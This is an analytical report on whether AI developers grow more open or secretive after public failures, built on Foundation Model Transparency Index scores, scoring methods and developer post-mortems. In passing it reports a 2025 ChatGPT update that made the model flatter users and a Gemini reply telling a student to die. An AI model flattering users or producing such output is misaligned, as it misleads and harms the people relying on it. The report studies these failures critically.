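# Do AI developers become more open or more secretive after public failures? The evidence from transparency scores

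## The question and the terms it needs

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that its developer and others adapt to many uses. The models behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are examples. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and several other universities have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Index) to measure how much the leading developers tell the public about these models. The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, such as whether the developer discloses how much computing power it used to train the model and whether it discloses the risks it considered. A developer earns one point for each disclosure that meets the indicator's criterion.

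The average score in the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) was 37 points. It rose to 58 in the 2024 edition, then fell to just under 41 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). In the same years, AI products failed in public several times. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die (recounted in *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Did failures like these help raise the scores, help lower them, or make no difference?

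### Two rival hypotheses and a third possibility

A failure is prominent if major news outlets widely reported harmful or embarrassing behaviour by a released product or a tested model. Under the openness hypothesis, such a failure makes people trust the developer less, and the developer explains itself to regain that trust. Customers want to know whether the fault could recur, and if the developer keeps quiet, journalists will supply their own explanation.

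Anthropic's conduct in September 2025 fits this account. The company published a technical explanation of three infrastructure bugs that had intermittently degraded the answers of its model Claude. It wrote that it does not usually share so much detail about its infrastructure, but that the scope and complexity of the problems justified it (quoted in Willison, 2025).

There is an older precedent in the oil industry. In *The BP Oil Spill*, Heflin and Wallace examined the annual filings of oil and gas companies other than BP after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010. In the following year those companies disclosed more about their disaster plans, but Heflin and Wallace found no change in their disclosures about environmental liabilities, lawsuits, capital spending or regulation. The new openness was therefore narrow, and we can learn little from it about how BP itself behaved.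 Heflin and Wallace also describe a less flattering theory of such disclosures, called impression management, in which companies with poor records publish more to look concerned.

The secrecy hypothesis predicts the opposite, that a developer will publish less after a public failure because it saw critics, plaintiffs and rivals use its publications against it during the scandal. A document that names a risk can become evidence that the company knew about it, and a list of training data can give a copyright holder grounds to sue.

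Evidence for this pattern comes from shareholder lawsuits. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied the companies in 827 class actions over disclosure filed between 1996 and 2005. After the suits, the companies were less likely to issue an earnings forecast or hold a conference call about earnings. The forecasts they still issued did not extend as far ahead and gave wider ranges. The decline remained after controls for changes of chief executive and economy-wide trends. Rogers and Van Buskirk inferred that litigation encourages companies to make fewer statements for which they may later be held accountable. Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, questioned what the decline shows. One difficulty is that a sued company could drop its optimistic forecasts and keep issuing warnings,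 which few people would call secrecy. A suit over earnings forecasts is also only roughly comparable to a scandal over a chatbot.

Prominent failures may also have no measurable effect on general openness. Disclosure might depend on habit, customers and the law, and change little after a scandal. In *Environmental Disclosures in the Oil and Gas Industry*, Alciatore and Callaway Dee (2006) found that oil companies that reported more about the environment than their peers in 1989 still did so in 1998, even though disclosure rose across the industry as regulatory pressure grew. Wan and colleagues attribute the spread in AI developers' 2025 scores, from 14 to 95, to the priority each company gives to transparency rather than to pressures on the whole industry. This is close to the no-effect view, but a bad enough failure could still change a company's priorities.

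Allmendinger and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for inertia. They matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk warnings that the companies involved filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before and after each one. Only 23 incidents, about 1%, led to a revision that named the technology, product or harm. The study bears only indirectly on this report's question, because companies write these filings for investors and the sample leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

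### The documents

The Index team scores each developer on one model, its flagship. In 2023 the flagships were GPT-4 for OpenAI, PaLM 2 for Google and Llama 2 for Meta. Much of what the public knows about a flagship comes from the documents the developer publishes at release.

A model card describes a model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took the matter up, because the company had publicly committed to releasing such documents. A system card covers much the same things for the model together with the filters and rules around it. OpenAI describes safety testing for its big launches in system cards, such as the GPT-4o system card of August 2024.

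A published document may disclose little. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 ran to many pages but, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, gave "no further details about the architecture", the hardware or the training data. Companies often defend such omissions by saying that the information is proprietary, or that publishing it would weaken their market position or endanger society, none of which concerns a past failure.

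In this report, a post-mortem is a developer's published account of what went wrong, why, and what the developer changed in response. The practice comes from software engineering, where engineers often write post-mortems only for colleagues. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a post-mortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps taken to resolve it, its root causes and the follow-up meant to prevent a repeat.

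OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a clear example. It discusses the April 2025 ChatGPT update and the model's sycophancy, its tendency to please the user at the expense of good advice. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because a small user trial had gone well and none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The company called this the wrong decision and promised to add such tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

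### Openness, open weights and candour

In the openness hypothesis, "openness" means transparency, which is different from open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. Stanford HAI describes a model as open if its weights are publicly available, and a company as transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. A developer can release a model's weights without being transparent. IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offer their flagship models for download, but in the 2025 edition IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points for transparency, while the other three averaged 30.

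The other distinction is between general openness, which is how much a developer discloses about its models overall, and candour about a failure, which is how fully it explains a particular thing that went wrong. A developer can become more candid about failures while becoming less open in general, or the reverse. OpenAI published a long post-mortem on sycophancy in May 2025, but its Index score that December was 14 points below the previous year's.

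The scoring method helps explain this. *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), lists o3 as OpenAI's flagship model for that edition, whereas the failure concerned GPT-4o. Only two of the 100 indicators directly cover incident disclosure, one for security incidents and one for misuse. A chatbot flattering its ordinary users is neither, so even a perfectly frank account of the failure would have added little or nothing to the score.

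The opposite also happens. Meta added AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to the risks in its securities filings. Allmendinger and colleagues note that it did so without acknowledging that the risk had already occurred. Meta therefore disclosed more about its general risks without disclosing the actual event.

A developer can also make a public statement without being candid. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found that those responsible made some public statement after 541 of 1,060 AI incidents, or 51%. The count includes denials and justifications as well as apologies. In one case, Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash and released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. This was disclosure, and it may have been accurate, but Tesla released the logs to deny a fault in its system.

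A stricter definition of a response yields a far smaller number. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied the AI Incident Database, a public archive that volunteers and editors assemble mainly from news reports. Its editors record a response only when a party allegedly responsible for the system has officially and directly acknowledged the incident. Since they began recording responses, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. Much of the gap between 51% and 5.8% probably comes from the difference in definition, though the samples also differ.

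### What each hypothesis predicts

With these terms in place, the hypotheses make predictions about three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Openness hypothesis | Secrecy hypothesis | No effect on general openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index scores | The developer's score rises relative to those of developers without a failure, above all on risks, safeguards and monitoring | The score falls relative to those of developers without a failure, above all on training data, risk tests and other matters that outsiders can use against the company | The score moves with those of comparable developers |
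| Model cards and system cards | They appear with the model and cover the kind of failure that occurred | They appear late, shrink or do not appear | They keep to the developer's usual timing and detail |
| Account of the failure | A prompt post-mortem with causes and remedies | A short statement, a denial or silence | Frank or evasive, with no consequence for other disclosures |

The bottom row is the weakest of the three tests because a frank post-mortem fits both the openness hypothesis and the no-effect view. To distinguish them, we have to check whether the developer also becomes more open in its next system card or on indicators unrelated to the failure.

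A mixed result is also quite possible, though neither hypothesis in its simple form allows for it. Once newspapers have reported a failure, critics already know about it, so a developer reveals fairly little by explaining it, whereas a list of training data would give them new information. A company might therefore respond to the same scandal with a candid post-mortem and a less detailed model card.

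Promises of openness do not belong in any of the rows. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) quotes two chief executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants the company to be "extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the public deserves to know what is going on. Ritchie replies that developers could start at once by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model.

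### Why a fall after a failure does not show that the failure caused it

Suppose a developer's product fails in April, and its score in December is lower than the year before. The secrecy hypothesis predicts this drop, but it could have other causes. The scoring may have become stricter. The researchers rewrote the indicators for the 2025 edition and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, made several of them harder to satisfy. Or competition may have increased, leading every developer to withhold more, whether or not its products had failed. Competition would then be a confounder, a factor other than the failure that also affects openness and whose effect can be mistaken for the failure's. The company may instead have been in a hurry and skipped both the tests that would have caught the fault and the documentation that would have earned it points,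 so that haste caused both the failure and the low score.

The same mistake is easy to make with securities filings, where disclosure rose instead of falling. Allmendinger and colleagues found 99 incidents after which a company disclosed the type of risk involved for the first time. Much of this new disclosure would probably have happened without the incidents, even though each case, taken alone, looks like a company learning from its failure. Of the 99 incidents, 63 began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were widening the range of AI risks they disclosed. Disclosure had been rising across many types of risk together since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which suggests a shock common to all the companies.

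The usual remedy is to compare changes, a method known as difference-in-differences. In a hypothetical case, a developer's score drops by 15 points after a failure, while the scores of similar developers without a failure drop by 12. Only the remaining 3 points might be due to the failure, and with about a dozen developers in each edition, a gap that small could easily be chance. Other oil companies reacted to BP's spill, and AI developers may likewise change what they publish after a rival's failure. If they do, the failure has also affected the comparison group, and the difference between the groups will misstate its effect.

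## How the Index turns disclosures into a score

OpenAI scored 35 out of 100 in the 2025 edition. The Index team and the company took most of a year to produce that score, and more than one step in the process can change a score by about ten points. Comparisons of developers before and after a failure have to account for these steps.

### One hundred questions, one point each

If $x_{d,i}$ is 1 where developer *d* meets indicator *i* and 0 where it does not, the developer's score is the number of indicators met:

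$$S_d = x_{d,1} + x_{d,2} + \dots + x_{d,100}$$

All indicators count equally, and none can earn half a point. Publishing terms of use counts as much as disclosing the amount of computing power used in training, so a topic's share of the score depends on how many indicators cover it.

The team sorts the indicators into three domains. In 2025, the upstream domain had 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. The model domain had 30 on the model's properties, abilities, risks and safeguards, and on how the developer releases it. The downstream domain had 36 on distribution and use, including who uses the model, what rules the developer sets and what it monitors after release. In the two earlier editions, the domains had 32, 33 and 35 indicators respectively, before the team replaced most of the indicators.

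By our count of the scores in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI earned only 1 of its 35 points in the upstream domain, with 13 in the model domain and 21 in the downstream domain. It earned the upstream point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out.

This spread matters for the rival hypotheses because a developer's conduct can change a good deal while its total hardly moves. The openness hypothesis predicts gains above all on risks, safeguards and monitoring. By the same count, 22 of the 2025 indicators cover these subjects (5 on risks, 5 on safeguards trained into the model, 5 on safeguards around it and 7 on monitoring after release), and OpenAI already met 17 of them. A company in that position would gain only 5 points if it answered a scandal by disclosing everything the team asks about these subjects, and it could lose only one point by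 becoming more secretive about its training data.

### From invitation to publication

The team drafted the 2025 indicators between January and March, and outside reviewers and an advisory board then checked them. In late April the team wrote to 23 companies. Seven, including OpenAI, agreed to report on themselves. The team also scored Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Midjourney, which had not agreed, because it judged them too important to leave out.

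The Index did not score the rest. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia all declined to take part. Wan and colleagues report that one company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this type of transparency does not suit a business that sells to other businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy. The average score therefore leaves out several large companies.

Each participating company chose its flagship model in consultation with the team, which asked it to consider the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. Companies had also chosen their own models the year before, which Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) named as a weakness in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They knew too little about each company to confirm that the chosen model was its most significant one, and a developer might submit the model it had documented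 best.

The companies then had four weeks, or up to six on request, to write an answer for each of the 100 indicators. In July and August, two team members independently scored every answer and settled disagreements by discussion. The team sent the initial scores to all 13 companies, including those that had not taken part, and gave them a week to reply.

Long exchanges by email and video call often followed. On average, a company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and its score rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. The final average was 40.69, so nearly a quarter of it (9.71 ÷ 40.69 = 24%, calculated for this report) was added after the first scoring. As Wan and colleagues acknowledge, the score depends partly on how much work a company puts into answering the team. After a last check by the companies, the team published the reports with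 the scores.

### A point won and a point lost

Each entry in OpenAI's published report contains the company's statement, any supporting quotations, the score, the scorers' reason for it, the criterion, and an invented example of a sufficient answer.

Indicator 77 covers whether a developer runs a public bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, that includes its model. To earn the point, the developer must describe which flaws qualify, which do not, how to submit a report and what the rewards are. OpenAI answered that it runs such a programme on the platform Bugcrowd and pays between $200 and $20,000. The programme covers authentication flaws and data exposure but excludes jailbreak prompts, which trick a model into ignoring its rules, and hallucinations, a model's confident falsehoods. The scorers awarded the point because OpenAI had set out the scope, exclusions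 and rewards, even though the programme excludes most of the chatbot behaviour that makes the news.

Indicator 83 requires a developer to explain how users can submit feedback and to publish a summary of what they submit. OpenAI described ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and a public feedback form, but stated that it does not publish a summary. It scored 0 because it met only one of the two conditions. The supporting quotations also include a line from a product post-mortem about the company's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in its internal tests. That line did not count toward the score because it describes how OpenAI uses the feedback, while the indicator requires a summary of the feedback itself.

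Small differences in the wording of indicators can decide a point. OpenAI gave much the same description of its outside testers, among them the American and British government AI institutes, for three indicators, but earned a point on only one. That was the indicator on who assesses the model's risks, for which the scorers accepted the names of two parties. For special access to the model, they wanted statistics on every organisation that had it, and for evaluation before release, they wanted the terms of the tests and any payments.

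### What a point means

A developer earns points for disclosing what it does, even if it discloses that it does nothing. A company with no bug bounty, for example, earns the point for indicator 77 by saying so. The same rule applies to risk thresholds (the levels of danger at which a developer would delay or block a release), a process for reporting flaws, legal protection for outside researchers and a body that reviews models before release. By this report's count, developers can earn the point on at least 20 of the 100 criteria by saying they have no such practice or limits. In principle, a company with few safeguards could score well on safeguards by disclosing that it has few.

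Under another group of criteria, a developer can earn points without having the information requested. For example, a developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy and water its training run used or how much carbon it emitted. It still earns these points if it explains what information it lacks and why. Wan and colleagues introduced this rule partly in response to conversations with companies.

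These rules make sense in a measure of transparency, since it is useful for a customer to know that a developer has no oversight body. But they apply unevenly. OpenAI earned no point for admitting that it publishes no feedback summary, though it would have earned one for admitting that it had no bug bounty. Developers can also miss points by not disclosing that they lack something. Bommasani and colleagues note that in 2024 several developers of open-weight models missed points on safeguards because they never stated explicitly that they had applied none.

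Refusing to answer is different from admitting that something doesn't exist. For 27 indicators in the 2025 edition, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary, and Wan and colleagues treat such answers as opacity.

The all-or-nothing rule also hides differences in the quality of disclosures. For its 2024 report, AI21 Labs gave exact numbers for the two kinds of processor it had used in training. A year later it gave a rounded total and an approximate split between makers. Wan and colleagues cite this as a disclosure that became less precise while its score stayed the same.

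### Three editions and three ways of gathering evidence

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 (of 19 contacted) | 13 (of 23 contacted) |
| Source of the evidence | The team's search of public sources | Reports by the companies | Reports by 7 companies; reports by the team, with an AI agent's help, on 6 |
| Decisions scored twice | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| Disagreements | 148 | 206 | 138 |
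| Agreement | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Companies' chance to respond | Two-week rebuttal | Several weeks of exchanges | One week for a first reply, then further exchanges |

In 2023 the team searched for public information using a fixed protocol. All ten developers replied to their draft scores, and eight contested some of them. In 2024 the team asked companies for reports instead, because searching took a lot of work, might miss documents and often yielded statements only indirectly relevant to an indicator. The reports solved these problems but changed what the team was measuring. A company could now earn a point for a fact it first published in its report to the team. Companies did this for 16.6 indicators on average, and Bommasani and colleagues calculate that the new information added 14.2 points to the average score.

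Company reports can also lower scores. In 2023 the team sometimes found a passage in a developer's documents that satisfied an indicator even though the developer had not thought so. Under the 2024 rules, a developer that overlooked such a passage scored 0 on that indicator.

For the six companies that wrote no report in 2025, the team returned to searching websites, model cards, research papers and regulatory filings. It also used an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, to search the same kinds of sources. Wan and colleagues found that the agent missed information the team had found on an average of 8 indicators per company, but found information the team had missed on 13. The team did better on the upstream domain, where the evidence is deep in a few technical documents, and the agent did better downstream, where the evidence is scattered over many pages. The agent also returned irrelevant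 material that looked relevant, so team members checked everything it found.

The comparison gives some reason to doubt the 2023 scores. If a practised team overlooked relevant material on about 13 indicators per company in 2025, it probably overlooked some in 2023 too, when it had no agent to help. The companies' rebuttals will have corrected some of these omissions, and not every overlooked passage would have earned a point.

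### How far two scorers agree

Two scorers who both award few points will often agree by chance, so their 89.4% agreement has to be compared with the rate expected by chance. Before the companies responded, the average score was 40.69 − 9.71 = 30.98, so the scorers had awarded a point in about 31% of cases. Two scorers awarding points at random at that rate would agree in 0.31² + 0.69² = 57.2% of cases. The real scorers were (0.894 − 0.572) ÷ (1 − 0.572) = 0.75 of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This calculation, made for this report, approximates Cohen's kappa, for which 0.75 is good but well short of perfect.

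The 138 disagreements average between 10 and 11 per developer, and the team settled each one by discussing it. A gap of two or three points between developers could therefore depend on the outcomes of a few of those discussions.

Both scorers also belonged to the team that wrote the indicators. Their agreement shows that colleagues read the criteria alike, but outsiders might read them differently. Bommasani and colleagues said later editions might use scorers from outside the team. Readers can check many of the judgements because the published reports give the reason for each.

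### Who writes the report

In 2025 the companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. Wan and colleagues give scores of 95 for IBM, 72 for Writer, 66 for AI21 Labs, 41 for Google, 39 for Amazon, 35 for OpenAI and 31 for Meta, an average of 379 ÷ 7 = 54. Among the companies whose reports the team wrote, Anthropic scored 46, Mistral 18, and Midjourney and xAI 14 each, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had 58 between them. Their average is 150 ÷ 6 = 25. (Both averages were calculated for this report. The paper also prints 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in places, but only 46 and 31 reproduce its overall average of 40.69.)

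Wan and colleagues' main explanation is that a company writing its own report can release information that no outsider could find, such as an organisation chart. The pattern across domains supports this. Outsiders can rarely discover upstream facts, such as the cost of a training run, and on 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored at all, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones.

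The other explanation is that companies unwilling to write a report are less transparent anyway. To test this, Wan and colleagues picked six indicators that a developer can satisfy only by making something public, such as its model weights or code. The team would have found this material even without a report. Companies that wrote reports met an average of 4.6 of the six indicators, and the others met 3.5.

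The test understates that gap, which looks modest next to the twofold difference in total scores, because all 13 companies passed two of the six indicators, the change log and the terms of use. On the other four, companies that wrote no report met an average of 1.5, compared with 2.6 for those that wrote one, or 58% as many (calculated for this report). That is not far from the ratio for the whole Index, which is 25 to 54, or 46%. Reluctance to disclose may therefore explain more of the difference in total scores than Wan and colleagues suggest, though four indicators are too few to be sure.

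A company can also score well without writing its own report. Anthropic did not write one in 2025, but it engaged extensively with the Index team after seeing its draft scores, and it finished ahead of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote their own. Even so, a change in who writes the report can be mistaken for a change in openness. Anthropic and Mistral both wrote their own reports in 2024, but the team wrote them in 2025.

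### Conflicts of interest and objections

Several team members have ties to companies they score, which they disclose in their papers. Kevin Klyman, a lead author of all three editions, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that the scores were final by then and that another lead author, Rishi Bommasani, independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024. In 2023 he also worked on projects affiliated with BigCode, part of the group that came first in the 2024 edition. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020. Percy Liang consulted for Microsoft until May 2023 and co-founded Together AI, an AI company that the Index does not score.

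The two Stanford institutes behind the project have partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM's 95 is the highest score in the Index's history. Wan and colleagues say that these relationships did not affect the results. Double scoring gives little protection against a bias that a whole institute might share. IBM's public answers are a better safeguard, because sceptics can check whether they justify the score.

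Several companies objected that some indicators did not apply to their kind of business and asked the team to mark them as not applicable. The team refused because its yes-or-no scoring has no such category, though Bommasani and colleagues accept that this is a limitation. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses often share information with their customers but not with the public, and they get no credit for it. The objection became somewhat weaker in 2025, when the three highest scorers were all companies that sell mainly to other businesses.

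Wan and colleagues argue that the indicator on protecting model weights from theft requires so little detail that answering it weakens security little, if at all. This is their response to the common worry that publishing security measures helps attackers. Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough to earn the point, though they cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

The team itself has raised two further problems. In the first edition, the scorers were generous and usually rounded half-met criteria up, so some scores were higher than the companies' documents justified. Companies may also write their disclosures to earn points rather than to inform people, as with any published target. In 2025 the team sent companies a sample answer for every indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers copied the format of the samples. IBM's answers still included facts that most of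 its rivals withhold, such as an estimate that its model had cost about $10 million to build, of which $4 million went on processing data.

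## How scores changed from 2023 to 2025, and how much of the change is real

The average Index score rose by 21 points between the first edition, in October 2023, and the second, in May 2024. By December 2025 it had fallen by 17. One could read this as a burst of openness followed by a retreat, and go looking for the scandals that caused the turn. But the team changed its method, its questions and its list of companies along the way, and each of these changes moved the average. The scores of individual companies are a better guide. Eleven developers have scores from more than one edition:

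| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change 2023–24 | Change 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | +50 | −9 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | +29 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +15 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | +7 | −6 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | +6 | −29 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | +1 | −14 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | – | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | – | +16 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | – | −37 |
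| Hugging Face and partners | 53 | 85 | – | +32 | – |
| Stability AI | 47 | 58 | – | +11 | – |

The Index papers give many of these figures only as changes, so some cells are calculated. For example, OpenAI scored 35 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues report was 13 points below its 2023 score, so its 2023 score was 48. Stability AI's 2024 score of 58 is what remains of that year's total after subtracting every other developer's points. Its 2023 score of 47 is the bottom of the range that Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives for the highest scorers. With these figures, the eight developers in both of the first two editions gained an average of 151 ÷ 8 = 18.9 points, which matches the published 19.

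Wan and colleagues also say in one passage that Meta's score has fallen 23 points since 2024, but that is its fall since 2023. Its fall since 2024 is 29 points (60 − 31), as they say elsewhere. Hugging Face's row is also an imperfect comparison, because the company had different partners in the two years and the team scored a different model.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Two publications from 2026 could be mistaken for newer evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, states that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before, but this repeats the 2025 result. The other is the journal version of Wan and colleagues' 2025 paper.

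Averages and differences below that carry no attribution are calculations made for this report from the published scores.

### Why scores rose in 2024

Changes in the list of companies explain little of the rise. The eight developers in both editions averaged 39.4 points in 2023 (315 ÷ 8) and 58.3 in 2024 (466 ÷ 8). All eight gained, and their average rose by 18.9 points, compared with 20.9 for all the companies in each edition.

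Most of the rise came from the switch to company reports, in which companies disclosed new information that added 14.2 points to the average. Without those points, the 2024 average would have been 57.9 − 14.2 = 43.7, only about 7 points above the 2023 figure. Some of the remaining rise may come from documents that companies published in the meantime, newer models with better documentation, or material that the first search missed.

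The scores of three of the eight companies are easier to compare because the team scored the same model both times. According to Bommasani and colleagues, these were AI21 Labs (Jurassic-2), Meta (Llama 2) and OpenAI (GPT-4). The two measurements were also only five months apart. For the first scores, Stanford CRFM counted only information that was public by 15 September 2023, and the companies wrote their reports the following February. AI21 Labs gained 50 points in that time, Meta 6 and OpenAI 1.

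AI21 Labs' score for Jurassic-2 rose from 25 points in 2023 to 75 in the 2024 edition, largely because the company disclosed new information when the team asked. It published its first model card for Jurassic-2 while the team was preparing that edition. New information accounted for roughly half of the 75 points, leaving about 37 for facts that were already public. That is about 12 points more than in 2023, which gives a rough idea of how much the first search had missed or the company had published since.

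OpenAI, by contrast, made only one new disclosure in 2024. It explained that it had released a tool for detecting machine-generated text and withdrawn it because it was inaccurate. OpenAI was admitting a failure, but one that had little to do with GPT-4's risks. Its score of 49 otherwise reflects the same disclosures as in 2023, so it does not support the idea that OpenAI was becoming more open before its score fell in 2025.

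Bommasani and colleagues counted 233 pieces of new information across all 14 companies, some of it substantial. The average score on the computing indicators rose from 17% to 51%. For the first time, six companies disclosed how much computing power they had used and four disclosed their energy use. Writer reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, which no outsider could have found out.

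Other gains mean less than they appear to. The average score on data labour (the people companies pay to write and label training data) rose from 17% to 50%. But three of the 14 developers earned their points by stating that they used no such labour from outside their own organisations. The other 11 averaged 36%.

Some scores fell even as the overall average rose. The average for access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. Google gained 7 points overall, but it lost two of the ten points for training data when Gemini 1.0 Ultra replaced PaLM 2 as its flagship. In the paper that reports the 21-point rise, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency in the field had been declining for several years and was unlikely to recover soon, so they evidently did not take the rise as proof that developers had become more open.

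### Breaking down the 2025 fall

The 14 companies in the 2024 edition averaged 57.93 points (811 in total), and the 13 in the 2025 edition averaged 40.69 (529 in total). The 17.24-point fall combines the effects of five developers leaving, four joining, and score changes among the nine that stayed.

| Step | Calculation | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers leave | 498 ÷ 9 − 811 ÷ 14 = 55.33 − 57.93 | −2.60 |
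| The nine that stay score differently | 443 ÷ 9 − 498 ÷ 9 = 49.22 − 55.33 | −6.11 |
| Four newcomers arrive | 529 ÷ 13 − 443 ÷ 9 = 40.69 − 49.22 | −8.53 |
| Total | 40.69 − 57.93 | −17.24 |

Changes in the list of companies therefore account for 11.1 of the 17.2 points, or 65%. The five that left (Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI, and Hugging Face with its partners) had averaged 62.6 points in 2024. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, with DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. The team had never scored these four before, and there is no evidence that they had been more open a year earlier.

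One flaw in the 2024 average of 58 is that it covers only the 14 companies that chose to write reports. The team invited xAI that year, but xAI didn't write one. Cohere and Inflection, which had averaged between 25 and 30 points in 2023, also declined. The seven companies that chose to write reports in 2025 averaged 54.1, not far below the 2024 figure.

Comparing the same companies across editions removes this problem. The table below does this for several groups of companies, called fixed panels.

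| Developers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the team scored | 37.0 | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| The nine in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| The seven of these that wrote their own reports both times | – | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| The six in all three editions | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |
| Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 |

The average score fell by 6.1 points among the nine companies, but by only 1.9 among the seven that wrote their own reports in both years. Most of the difference comes from Mistral and the rest from Anthropic, whose 2025 reports were both prepared by the team. Some of Mistral's fall may therefore reflect information the team could not find, though its score is so low that this can hardly explain the whole fall.

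Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a return to 2023 levels. This is true of the overall average, but the six companies with three scores still averaged 7 points higher in 2025 than in 2023. That average describes the six poorly because the gains came almost entirely from AI21 Labs (+41), Amazon (+27) and Anthropic (+10). Google gained one point, Meta lost 23 and OpenAI lost 13. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

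The results were worst for the four large developers in the last row, whose average rose by 7 points and then fell by 13.5, to 6 points below where it began. Their row is the most relevant to the effect of failures because these companies make some of the most widely used chatbots and have had much of the bad press. But four companies are a very small sample, and their scores fell by very different amounts from 2024 to 2025. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29.

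The average is also a misleading summary of the nine companies' scores. Seven scores fell, by an average of 14.6 points, while IBM's and Writer's rose by an average of 23.5. The median dropped from 55 to 41, more than twice as far as the mean. Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 102 points lost. Without them, the average would have risen slightly, because the other seven companies had a net gain of 11 points.

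### A changed ruler

Even when the same companies are compared, a 6-point fall does not necessarily mean that they disclosed less, because the team changed most of its indicators for 2025. Of the 100 indicators, it kept 9 unchanged, derived 36 by altering, splitting or merging old ones, and wrote 55 new ones.

A company can lose points when indicators are merged, even if it discloses the same information as before. The 2024 scheme had separate indicators for a model's inputs, outputs, components, size and architecture, which the 2025 scheme combines into one. A company that says its model accepts text and images and produces text, but keeps the size and architecture secret, could earn two points under the old scheme and earns none under the new one. In 2024 companies met 89% of the indicators on model basics. They averaged 38% on the nearest equivalent group in 2025, which also contains some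 harder questions, and Amazon, Google and OpenAI scored zero on it.

Splitting indicators has a similar effect on companies that don't disclose information. One indicator used to cover the amount of computing power. Now one covers the final training run and another covers the whole project, including experiments, so a company that withholds all these figures misses two points instead of one.

Elsewhere the team raised the standard because companies had been able to earn points with empty statements. A company could once earn the point for model capabilities by giving a clear description of several of them, even an incomplete one. It now has to list the capabilities that it specifically trained the model to improve after the initial training. To get credit for making its tests reproducible, a company must now publish the code and the prompts.

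Some of the changes made the Index easier. Companies used to have to describe all their data sources, and now they need only name the five largest. They can also now get credit for explaining why information is missing. The new standard was achievable for a company that wanted to meet it. In 2024 at least one company satisfied each of 96 indicators, and in 2025 IBM satisfied 95 by itself. IBM was disclosing information about a fairly small model for business customers, though, and a company with a much larger model may find it harder to disclose as much.

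Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* shows that a developer can disclose detailed information and still score zero. Meta disclosed that it had trained its Llama 4 models for 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The scorers gave no point for computing power in the final run or in the whole project, because Meta had not converted the figure into the number of arithmetic operations. They gave none for training time, because Meta had not stated it in days or weeks, and none for hardware, because Meta had named the chip but not said how many it used.

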